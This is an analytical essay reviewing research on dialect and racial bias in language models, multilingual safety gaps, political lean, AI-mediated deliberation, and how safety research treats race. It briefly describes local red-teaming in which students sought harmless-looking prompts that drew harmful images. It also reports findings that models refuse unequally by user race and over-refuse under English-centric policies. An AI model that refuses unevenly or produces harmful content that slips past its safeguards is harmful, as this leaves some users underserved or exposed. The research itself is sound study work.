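Most tests for racism in language models name a racial group and check what the model writes about it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) instead tested how models judge people whose race isn't mentioned. They adapted the "matched guise" method from sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' character.

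The researchers replaced the recordings with tweets. They put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be", and measured how likely the model was to continue with a word such as "lazy" or "intelligent". One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart in standard American English began "I am so happy". For matched pairs like this, they could compare the two probabilities:

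association of a word with the dialect = average of ln(probability after the dialect version / probability after the standard version)

If the model gave "lazy" a probability of 2 per cent after the dialect version and 1 per cent after the standard one, that pair would contribute ln 2, or about 0.69. Equal probabilities would contribute zero. The study used 2,019 matched pairs and repeated the test with 2,000 tweets in each dialect that differed in content, as real people's messages do. It covered 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

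Hofmann and colleagues compared the results with surveys of American racial stereotypes dating back to 1933. Three of the five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with the dialect ("ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid") were among the five that survey respondents chose most often for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. Overall, the models' associations with the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had recorded in people. But when the prompt named African Americans, most of the models produced associations more positive than any in the surveys.

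The prejudice also affected decisions. When asked to match speakers with occupations, the models associated African American English least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. In hypothetical criminal trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who used standard English. When the prompt described the defendant as having committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 per cent of African American English speakers and 22.8 per cent of standard English speakers. Every model except T5 favoured standard English speakers in both tests. T5 did not favour them in the sentencing test and was left out of the conviction test for technical reasons.

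These trials were artificial, so the percentages do not predict outcomes in real courts, but they show that dialect alone can change a model's decision. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with errors in it, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

To see what safety training did to the prejudice, they compared GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. They scored how favourable each model's associations were on a scale from −2 to 2:

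| What the prompt contained | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The words "African Americans" or similar | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Only text in the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt associations improved greatly, and the small change in the covert ones was not statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues correctly say that human feedback "exacerbates" the gap between the two, but the gap grew because the overt associations improved. Their stronger claim, that models trained with human feedback show more covert prejudice, does not follow from this comparison. The comparison also involves only one pair of models, which may differ in other ways.

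In this case the safety measure made an existing prejudice harder to see. Hofmann and colleagues worry that developers and users will take the improvement in overt attitudes as proof that the problem is solved. This resembles the legitimation argument, but with a misleading test result in place of an official certificate. Their explanation is that developers know about open racism and filter it out or train against it, whereas common human feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

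Larger models were better than smaller ones at processing African American English and showed less overt prejudice, but they showed more covert prejudice.

### Retests on newer models

Later studies have found covert dialect prejudice in newer models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 matched pairs of tweets to test Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. Each model rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. When the models rated tweets one at a time, they gave the standard English versions higher marks for good traits and lower marks for bad ones.

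The researchers measured the size of the difference by dividing the average gap in ratings by the standard deviation of the gaps. On this measure, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The difference in ratings for being articulate was between 0.59 and 0.69 across the three models, while the difference for determination was negligible.

Showing a model both versions side by side generally made the bias worse. DeepSeek-V3's differences grew by an average of 52 per cent. The pattern was less consistent in other versions of Llama. A firm that ranks applicants has to compare them, so a test that presents one applicant at a time could underestimate the harm in hiring.

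Kondapally and colleagues asked for ratings of the tweet's content, whereas Hofmann and colleagues asked about the person who wrote it. Some of the largest differences were in how articulate or unsophisticated a tweet seemed, and those ratings may partly reflect formality. Formality is a weaker explanation for the dialect's lower intelligence ratings.

Kondapally and colleagues found that labelling the dialect in the prompt often increased the bias, particularly in side-by-side comparisons, and they present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' earlier result on overt prejudice. Both results could be correct, because Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group rather than a dialect. Safety training may have taught models to describe African Americans favourably without reducing their bias against African American English.

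Similar prejudice exists outside the United States. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) tested ten models and found that all of them linked dialect speakers with stereotyped traits. Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave them occupations that require less education. More than 40 per cent of Germans speak a regional dialect, so this bias could affect many people.

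Kondapally and colleagues tested models from 2024. The much stronger models released since then may behave better, but their greater capability is not a good reason to expect it. The result on model size from Hofmann and colleagues supports this doubt, and so does a study by Bai and colleagues that Haq and Saldías cite. In that study, larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, tended to show more implicit bias than smaller ones.

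### When users say who they are

A model may also treat users differently depending on what they say about themselves. Haq and Saldías summarise an experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who placed short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answered less accurately when the biography described someone with little education, weak English or a home outside the United States. They also withheld information from these users more often and were more likely to sound patronising.

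Haq and Saldías asked two models from 2025, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, to complete the openings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions of the prompt, the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no biography but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

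Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user said "Black" instead of "White", and 1.8 points less likely when the user said "Singaporean". Only one word changed, so this is good evidence that Gemma treated users unequally. Haq and Saldías attribute the difference to safety filters that react to racial terms.

Their evidence that safety training is the cause is weaker. Of 1,743 failures to complete a sentence, only 38 were outright refusals, and the White profile received the most of these (15). The other 98 per cent were "soft refusals", such as Gemma asking for the full prompt. Since the prompts were unfinished sentences, Gemma may often have misinterpreted the task instead of avoiding a risky answer. Black users would still get worse service, but safety training might not be responsible.

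The biography also seems to have mattered more than the race it mentioned. Out of roughly 2,200 prompts, Gemma gave 630 soft refusals to the Black profile, compared with an average of 424 for the White and Singaporean profiles. Without a biography, there were 95 soft refusals for standard English, 116 for African American English and 16 for Singaporean English. Haq and Saldías conclude that users get better results by "sounding like" a group than by saying they belong to it. But without a biography, African American English received slightly more soft refusals than standard English, so its improvement came with dropping the biography.

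Answers to prompts in African American English and Singaporean English were also slightly more negative about the people they described. The researchers tested each dialect with only one short instruction, which they wrote with a language model's help, so speakers' own messages might produce different results.

### Unequal protection across languages

The inequality is larger between languages than between dialects. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* that people who use "low-resource" languages, which have little digital text, get models that are both less safe and less useful. These languages can still have many speakers, as Javanese does with about 83 million.

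Their main evidence comes from a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 in 19 languages. The model produced harmful content in about 1 per cent of cases in English and 35 per cent in low-resource languages, with rates of 32 per cent in Hausa and 38 per cent in Igbo. It nearly always followed instructions in English, but did so only about 80 per cent of the time in low-resource languages.

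Lucas and colleagues link this loss of usefulness to unnecessary refusals. They argue that a safety policy written for English speakers may treat a question about Muslim religious practice as extremism, or a discussion of colonial violence as hate speech. That is plausible, but the 20-point drop measures how well GPT-4 followed instructions, not how often it refused harmless questions, so the evidence for weaker protection is better than the evidence for excessive refusal.

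The same 2024 study helps trace the problem to safety training. Before the training, Llama 2 gave harmful answers at similar rates in high-resource and low-resource languages, 77.4 and 80.4 per cent. Afterwards the rates were 35.6 and 57.0 per cent. The training made the model safer for both groups but widened the gap from 3 percentage points to more than 21. A developer who tested only in English would therefore greatly overestimate how well the model protected speakers of low-resource languages.

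Lucas and colleagues blame the reward models. When predicting which of two answers people prefer, multilingual reward models were right 63 to 66 per cent of the time in high-resource languages but only 49 to 50 per cent in low-resource ones, which is no better than guessing. Training a language model to maximise these scores in low-resource languages would push it towards answers that speakers were no more likely to prefer.

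Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that their key figures come mainly from one study and need replication in more languages. Sabadin and colleagues cite similar evidence from Deng and colleagues, who found that low-resource languages were about three times as likely as high-resource ones to elicit harmful content, even when users were not trying to get it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, accepts that safety can degrade outside English but considers it unclear whether the model, the filters around it or both are at fault. A reward model that guesses at random could explain a failure in the model but not in a separate filter.

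Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems in 11 languages on pairs of similar-looking messages, one harmful and one harmless. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse than an individual native speaker at telling the two apart. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew.

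They also explain how a common fairness test can hide the problem. A filter that never flags anything in some language as abuse will have a false-alarm rate of zero for that language. If testers report only false alarms, the filter may seem fairest to speakers of the language in which it performs worst.

According to an Amnesty International report cited by Sabadin and colleagues, Meta's moderation systems failed to detect and respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the conflict in northern Ethiopia, while its algorithms amplified that content. The critics see this as a case where weak safety measures let ethnic hostility spread.

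### Testing with local people

Developers cannot fix a failure they have not noticed. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab to test text-to-image models. They held workshops on AI safety, then asked students to find prompts that looked innocent but produced harmful images. The students submitted 26,139 prompt-image pairs, with explanations of what was wrong.

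Many of the failures would have been hard for outsiders to spot. A Ghanaian participant asked for a picture of a surgeon from the Ewe people performing heart surgery, and the model drew a white man operating on a sheep. A request in Punjab for Diwali scenes produced scenes from Holi, a different festival. Some Nigerian participants objected to a picture of a cat's eye because local people associate cats with witchcraft.

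The local tests covered a wider range of subjects than an earlier online challenge, whose participants came mostly from North America. The online prompts mentioned something specific to a culture more often (74 per cent against 58), but they focused heavily on art, while the local prompts dealt more with food, ritual and social relations. One person had supplied much of the online data, which shows how easily an open challenge can reflect a single participant's interests.

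Rastogi and colleagues also found that two filters sometimes judged a request differently after translation into English. The errors went both ways. In one example, a harmless request for a picture of a man holding a rope was judged unsafe when the word for rope was in a local language.

The project found faults but did not repair the models, so it shows that local testing works for discovering harm. The work was also hard on some of the students. In Punjab, where the researchers paid for a counsellor, roughly 39 per cent of the students used the service.

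Local knowledge does not settle what a filter should block. Student participants flagged a picture of a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque in Hyderabad, and they could explain why it might offend. But blocking such images to respect one group's religious norms would restrict another group's expression, so developers would still need a reason to side with the people offended.

### How far better data closes the gap

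The clearest evidence on repairing unequal safety measures comes from a second experiment by Lucas and colleagues, who tested 20 safety classifiers on harmful content in 50 dialects of English. Using dialects of one language avoids the difficulties of translation and different scripts. At first, the classifiers were 82.8 per cent accurate on standard American English but averaged 67.1 per cent across the dialects.

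Giving the classifiers eight examples in the prompt reduced the gap to 1.8 points, but mainly by lowering accuracy on standard English to 67.7 per cent. Training on examples in the dialects worked better, raising accuracy to 97.4 per cent and cutting the average gap to 0.2 points or less. Other developers have reported progress across languages. *MrGuard* (2025), for example, found that training a filter to reason about prompts improved its classification in several languages.

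These results suggest that much of the inequality is technical harm, because developers can remove it by changing the system. The largest initial gap (27.2 points) was for White Zimbabwean English, whose speakers were a privileged minority under colonial rule. This supports that interpretation, and it does not fit well with Lucas and colleagues' claim that the largest disparities are concentrated among people most exposed to harm from algorithms. A classifier may fail on a dialect simply because its training data contained little of it.

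However, the retrained classifiers still missed harmful content more often in six dialect communities, by 5.6 to 6.4 percentage points. Lucas and colleagues argue that later training cannot fully make up for what pre-training left out, and want developers to build in safety from the start. They cite another team's method that reduced harmful output by 78 to 89 per cent across languages.

Sabadin and colleagues doubt that a shortage of data is the whole explanation. They point out that filters misread African American English even though it is a variety of English, the language for which developers have the most data. But African American English made up less than 0.2 per cent of documents in the datasets that Haq and Saldías mention. The labelling experiments are better evidence for Sabadin and colleagues' view. If annotators with racist beliefs label the dialect as toxic, collecting more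 of their labels will make the classifier reproduce their prejudice more closely.

Improving the data may require more examples of a dialect, which costs money but raises no deep disagreement. It may instead require different people to judge the examples, and the developer must then decide whose judgement of offensiveness should count. That decision involves the kind of authority that critics want to examine, even though the resulting repair is technical.

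The scarcity may also have a structural cause. Of the 207 safety studies that Lucas and colleagues reviewed, 189 were entirely or mainly about English. They argue that unless multilingual safety becomes a core requirement, companies will rationally underinvest in languages that bring in less business. With the American health algorithm, too, unequal access to care produced the misleading data, and a better design removed much of the bias. Engineers can often fix a filter without changing the market incentives behind the problem, but someone has to pay for the work.

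It is unclear who is responsible for that work, partly because, as Silva and Oduro found, researchers mostly publish studies of racial harm as ethics rather than safety. Governments and companies have begun to address the language gap. Commitments launched at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 included testing models in several languages. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes this commitment as the first of its kind. The commitments are voluntary, so companies that sign them have no legal duty to run the tests.

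## What aligned models inherit from political polarisation

Raters' attitudes to race affect which messages a filter learns to block, and their party politics may too. The charge that AI safety research helps sustain political division combines the claim that models absorb partisan divisions from their data and raters with the claim that widely used models deepen those divisions. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second, because a left-leaning chatbot could leave its users' opinions unchanged or even bring opponents closer together.

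### How researchers measure political lean

Most measurements of models' political leanings use questionnaires written for people. The Political Compass Test, for example, asks whether the respondent agrees with a list of statements and converts the answers into two scores, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. *POW* (2025) reports that David Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political tests, and 14 of them put it on the left. In 2024 he found that 23 of 24 models were left of centre. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found every model it tested in the economically left, socially libertarian quadrant of the Political Compass.

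These tests can mislead. The Political Compass has no neutral option, so a model that would normally set out both sides of an issue has to pick one, and its choice may depend on how the researcher asks. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, ran the test on eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of wording, answer format, order of options and other conditions. The phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected the scores, but most of the models still leaned libertarian-left when their scores were averaged over the conditions. A single test is therefore a more reliable guide to a model's general direction than to its exact position.

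Whoever writes a political questionnaire also decides where the centre is, and an answer that is moderate in one country may be radical in another. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) instead had models predict votes and compared their predictions with how real parties had voted in parliament. The models were left-leaning or centrist, with a clear bias against right-conservative parties.

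*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) used a task closer to everyday use, asking four models for neutral summaries of 1,018 news reports from centrist outlets. It then compared the summaries with left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same events. Gemini leaned right compared with the other models, and GPT leaned slightly left. So the lean varies by model and task.

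*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that a left lean must exist because so many papers report one. Their number is less persuasive where the papers use the same flawed questionnaire, which makes the parliamentary result more valuable.

The cause is less certain. *The Hidden Bias* attributes the lean to training data, much of it from Western sources. But *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models lean further left than their base models, which suggests that post-training adds to the lean. This comparison does not show how much the reward model contributes, because developers also train models to imitate sample answers, which may have their own lean.

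*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* claims that aligned models cannot avoid leaning left. But Rozado shifted models' answers by fine-tuning the models on politically slanted text. A defender of the claim could reply that a model pushed to the right is no longer properly aligned, but then the claim depends on how one defines alignment.

The public is politically divided but the models mostly lean left, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment copies present society. The lean is more consistent with Peter and Devlin's view that models reflect the particular people who align them. It does not weaken the evidence of discrimination, because models that Hofmann and colleagues tested could describe African Americans favourably and still be prejudiced against speakers of African American English.

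### Raters who disagree by party

Partisan disagreement can enter a model through the people who label its training data. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) examined how crowd workers labelled social media posts about American elections. It measured the association between raters' politics and their labels with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Ideology had an association of 0.27 with the speculation label and 0.17 with the hate speech label. Conservatives used the speculation label less and the hate speech label more, so conservative raters do not always make a filter more permissive. Party affiliation had little association with the conspiracy theory label (0.07) and no notable association with the satire label.

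Whether annotators' politics affects their labels depends on the question. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), Democrats, Republicans and independents labelled social media comments about COVID-19 vaccination. Their politics significantly affected how they classified a comment's subject, but not whether they thought the writer had been vaccinated or regretted it. Even when classifying the subject, Democrats and Republicans agreed with each other about as much as either group agreed with independents, so party explained only a small part of the disagreement.

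*Hope vs. Hate* (2025) found that raters from different parties labelled comments on LGBTQ+ news differently. Classifiers trained separately on each group's labels also differed along party lines, though they disagreed less than the raters did. This is direct evidence that a model can absorb a political division, although the study concerns classifiers and not chatbots.

Developers can resolve some of these disagreements. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes a continuum from disagreement that better study design would reduce to disagreement that follows from who the raters are. The experiment by Sap and colleagues, in which annotators called fewer tweets offensive once they knew the dialect, belongs near the study-design end. A dispute over whether a joke about a religion is hateful may belong near the other end, in which case clearer instructions would only tell raters whose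 view to adopt.

Partisans may also overestimate how much they disagree. A 2024 study by Solomon and colleagues, cited in *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), concluded that Democrats and Republicans agree on which hate speech to censor but do not know it. If so, a developer could filter the clearest cases without taking a side, and would need to take one only on the rest.

### The dispute over neutrality

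In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), an executive order that treats some corrections for bias as political bias. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

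The order's examples make a good case for it. One AI model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but accepted the same request for other races. The first model misrepresented history to correct an imbalance, and neither model's correction improved anyone's access to jobs or medical care. Defenders can add that a few companies supply these models, and that a government serving people of all parties should not unknowingly buy models that reflect those companies' politics. Peter and Devlin have a similar worry about who aligns models, but from the opposite political side. The order also says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market, and it lets vendors comply by disclosing their instructions to the model.

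Critics who say that neutrality favours the status quo can point to the order's definition of DEI, which includes "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Because systemic racism is a form of structural harm, the order classes the critics' explanation of inequality as ideology whether or not it is correct in a given case. If an official asked a model about the spending gap between Black and white patients that Obermeyer and colleagues described, an answer that avoided unequal access to care would sound neutral but leave out a cause. Zajko's point about conserving the existing social order applies here, because scrutinising only the corrections to a pattern treats the pattern itself as if nobody had chosen it.

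The order's definition is therefore broader than its examples justify. A rule against false or hidden corrections would deal with the Viking pictures without discouraging a model from explaining a documented inequality. The truth-seeking principle might even require that explanation. Critics have to defend each correction on its merits, since an intention to reduce bias does not make a picture accurate.

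OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House budget office, has since turned the order into contract rules. It restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI" and requires agencies to ask vendors for a usage policy, documentation about the model, resources for users and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies may also ask which outputs the vendor's safety filters restrict and how the model performed in bias tests. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) described the guidance as closer to the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures, and the guidance lapses in December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

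The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, then drafted a standard clause for AI contracts. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final version drops most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. But the government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says formal rulemaking will follow.

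In Will's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter clause leaves less room for political misuse, though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

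The Pentagon has kept closer to the original order. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a memo of 20 October says compliance is mandatory and provides contract templates, which officials can adapt to each purchase. So the order was still in force in late 2026, but what it required in practice varied by agency and contract.

### Whether talking with a model divides people

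To show that models deepen division, researchers would have to find that political camps move further apart when people use models. Several recent experiments suggest the opposite, though most tested tools designed to bring people together.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in two waves, the first with 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans. Participants discussed politics with a chatbot that represented a group, and conversations that defied their expectations reduced polarisation. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), 711 Americans in 80 sessions held four three-minute group discussions. Some received AI suggestions while writing their messages, and the study found that this help can make people less likely to cluster with those who share their opinions. Neither experiment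 measured the effect of asking an ordinary chatbot about immigration every week for a year.

Critics sometimes rely on evidence about social media. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) argues that alignment makes models' answers less diverse, and warns that present harms could escalate. To support the warning, Rios-Sialer says that recommendation algorithms have fostered echo chambers, amplified polarisation and in some cases contributed to violence and even genocide. But a recommendation algorithm selects other people's posts, while a chatbot writes its own answers. A chatbot that gives everyone much the same answer may pull users towards one view instead of driving them apart. Chatbots could still divide people if each political camp adopted a model that favoured its views, and a visible political lean might encourage that. According to *Prioritize Economy or Climate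 Action?* (2025), Westfield and colleagues found that people perceive a leftward slant in many models and prefer more neutral answers.

Changing people's opinions is not always harmful. *DeliberationBench* (2026) judges models' influence against deliberative polling, in which researchers survey a representative group, give its members time and resources to consider an issue, and survey them again. Average opinions often change substantially. Opposing camps can move closer together on complex policy questions, but this is less likely on symbolic issues tied to identity. By this standard, a model's influence is harmless if careful discussion would have changed people's minds in the same way.

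### The Habermas Machine

The most detailed figures come from the Habermas Machine, a system that looks for statements acceptable to people on opposite sides. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. In experiments with 5,734 British residents, small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

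Each participant first writes a short opinion in private. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a reward model predicts how each participant would rank them. The system runs a simulated election with the predicted rankings and shows the group the winning statement. Participants write criticisms of it, and the system produces revised statements, which the participants rank themselves. Ordinary RLHF merges everyone's choices into one score, but this reward model keeps a separate ranking for each person until the vote. The voting rule prevents near-copies of a statement from splitting its support and changing the result.

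To compare the system with people, the researchers paid one member of each of 75 groups to act as mediator, with a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56 per cent of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers controlled for their greater length (about 126 words against 105).

Opinions also moved closer together. The study measured agreement as the percentage on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the majority can raise the score from 20 to 60, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five groups. In one set of groups, the share in complete agreement rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not change among another 372 people who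 read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator.

Tessler and colleagues also found signs of similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. The benefit may therefore come from this kind of mediation, in which a mediator hears each person privately, rather than from AI itself.

The researchers then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 per cent. There was weaker evidence that support grew for a higher minimum wage, net zero emissions and encouraging national pride. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Most of these shifts were towards positions usually associated with the left, so the political lean of language models is an obvious possible explanation. Tessler and colleagues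 tested whether slanted group statements explained the shifts and concluded that they did not. However, their test placed each statement on a scale between agreeing and disagreeing, so it could miss a slant in the choice of arguments.

### When consensus buries a claim

A statement that everyone agrees on may leave out what a minority most wanted. Suppose five employees at the invented firm discuss its rule of counting years spent on care against applicants. Four like the rule and one wants to abolish it. All five might endorse a statement that the firm should reward ability and respect people with caring duties. The group would be less divided, but the firm would keep rejecting the same applicants.

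The experiment offers some reassurance. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29 per cent. That weight rose to 36 per cent after the criticisms. But opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, and outside judges saw no difference between the machine and human mediators in whether statements included the minority's view. The weights also describe a statement's general position, so they do not measure whether a particular demand was kept.

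Several scholars object to the aim itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Alessandro Volpe's argument that Habermas did not want deliberation organised around consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández examines the idea of democracy built into the system, including the choice of what to optimise. Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (2025) that presenting technology as the remedy makes deliberation less political. These objections matter for discrimination because a claim for equality often starts without wide support. A system that searches for what everyone can already accept would find Wollstonecraft's argument for educating women more easily than de Gouges's.

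The system's designers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that an earlier version tried a voting method that considers only the most dissatisfied participant. This would let the employee who wants reform block an empty compromise, but it would also let one defender of the present rule block a statement calling for reform. If no statement passes, the present rule stays. The designers also warn that the reward model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, which would be like miscounting their votes.

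Minority views are easier to leave out when groups are larger. The same paper warns that seeking endorsement from thousands of people might produce short, bland statements. It suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding agreement at each table, and combining the results in stages. Participants could inspect the statements at every stage. But a view held by a tenth of residents, spread evenly, would have one supporter at each table. If every table left it out, it would never reach the later stages.

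Later trials suggest that support is an incomplete measure of a good statement. In *Agora* (2026), people using an AI tool that teaches consensus-finding wrote better statements than a control group, but the two groups' statements had similar predicted support. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tested an AI that helps people reflect on their views before they meet in groups of three but takes no part in the discussion. In 52.8 per cent of the groups that discussed federal funding for public broadcasting, nobody held an opposing view, so those groups provide no evidence of how well the method handles a minority.

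Another approach is to publish several statements instead of one. *Habermolt* (2026) describes Pol.is, a platform that groups participants by how they vote and shows where the groups disagree. It also describes a method by Fish and colleagues that selects a set of statements to represent opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. If a fifth of the employees want to abolish the rule on years out, roughly a fifth of the statements should reflect that. The published statements would then include their demand, though the firm's managers would still decide whether to act on it.

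## Which harms count as AI safety

Researchers who find that a toxicity filter blocks harmless messages in African American English usually publish the finding as ethics research, although the filter is a safety measure. Critics think this is typical of AI safety research, which they say defines harm in a way that leaves out much of what disadvantaged groups suffer. Readers can check this criticism against published papers, companies' rules and the mandates of public bodies.

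### What conference papers study

The largest count comes from Silva and Oduro, who analysed 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by seven mainstream conferences on machine learning or language processing and three on AI ethics. They based their predictions on Sylvia Wynter's critique and stated in advance which results would contradict them. One such result would have been a rise in research on racial harm at the mainstream conferences, alongside the rise in safety research.

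A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. It kept borderline papers as ethics or safety. A second pass with a much longer prompt then removed papers in which ethics or safety was only a minor concern. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5 per cent of those accepted) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent), with the sharpest rise between 2023 and 2024. Ethics stayed at roughly 5 to 7 per cent, and safety overtook it in 2025. The two kinds of paper also rely on different evidence:

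| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| include a study with people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| draw on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| include an audit | 0.4% | 4.9% |

One sentence about harm was enough for a paper to count in the first row. But the coding rules excluded general references to "harmful content" and papers that mentioned only catastrophic risk, so an abstract about stopping terrorists from making a virus would not count as mentioning harm to people. The 11 per cent measures attention to social harm and is a poor guide to whether safety researchers care about people.

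Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and six of those mentioned it just as a dataset attribute. Of the other two, one presented a method for interpreting image generators and also applied it to bias, and one drew on Indigenous thought to discuss the control of advanced AI. None of the 2,182 named Black or African-diaspora communities. Silva and Oduro looked separately at 91 papers that evaluate models for harm and trustworthiness, a category that explicitly includes biased outputs, and found none that made race a substantial topic.

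### How far the results depend on the definition

Silva and Oduro use the narrow definition of safety. They classify a paper on social bias in language models as ethics unless it studies bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. They acknowledge that this rule makes the claim "race research is classified as ethics" partly true by definition, and they offer three measures that they say do not depend on the classification.

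The number of safety papers that mention race depends on which harms count as AI safety. The model classified the papers before they were counted, and it put most papers on racial bias outside the safety category.

Vocabulary is a better measure. Silva and Oduro examined all 254 papers with a focus on race, whichever class they were in, to see whether each abstract described the racial harm in the language of safety or of ethics. Only three used safety language, alone or with ethics language. Even papers showing that detoxification or alignment training harms speakers of African American English described this as an ethics problem. However, the model's prompt included each paper's class, which may have influenced how it classified the vocabulary. The second model, used to check the results, had the same information, so the match between the two models' results does not rule out this influence.

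The place of publication is least affected by this problem, since no model had to interpret it. The three ethics conferences published 55 per cent of the race-focused papers but only 2.5 per cent of all papers. The four machine-learning conferences, where most safety research appears, published 12 per cent of the race-focused papers and 76.5 per cent of all papers. Language-processing conferences published a third of the race-focused papers and only a fifth of the total. Research on race is therefore scarce at machine-learning conferences but has a place in mainstream computer science. Silva and Oduro also looked for race only in papers they had classed as ethics or safety, so they would have missed, for example, a paper on racial differences in medical imaging that the model had classed as reliability.

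No safety paper names Black communities, but only 77 ethics papers (1.8 per cent) do. If safety papers that mention social harm had named Black communities as often as ethics papers that mention it, about six would have done so. Zero is still low, but most of the difference arises because safety abstracts rarely mention any social group.

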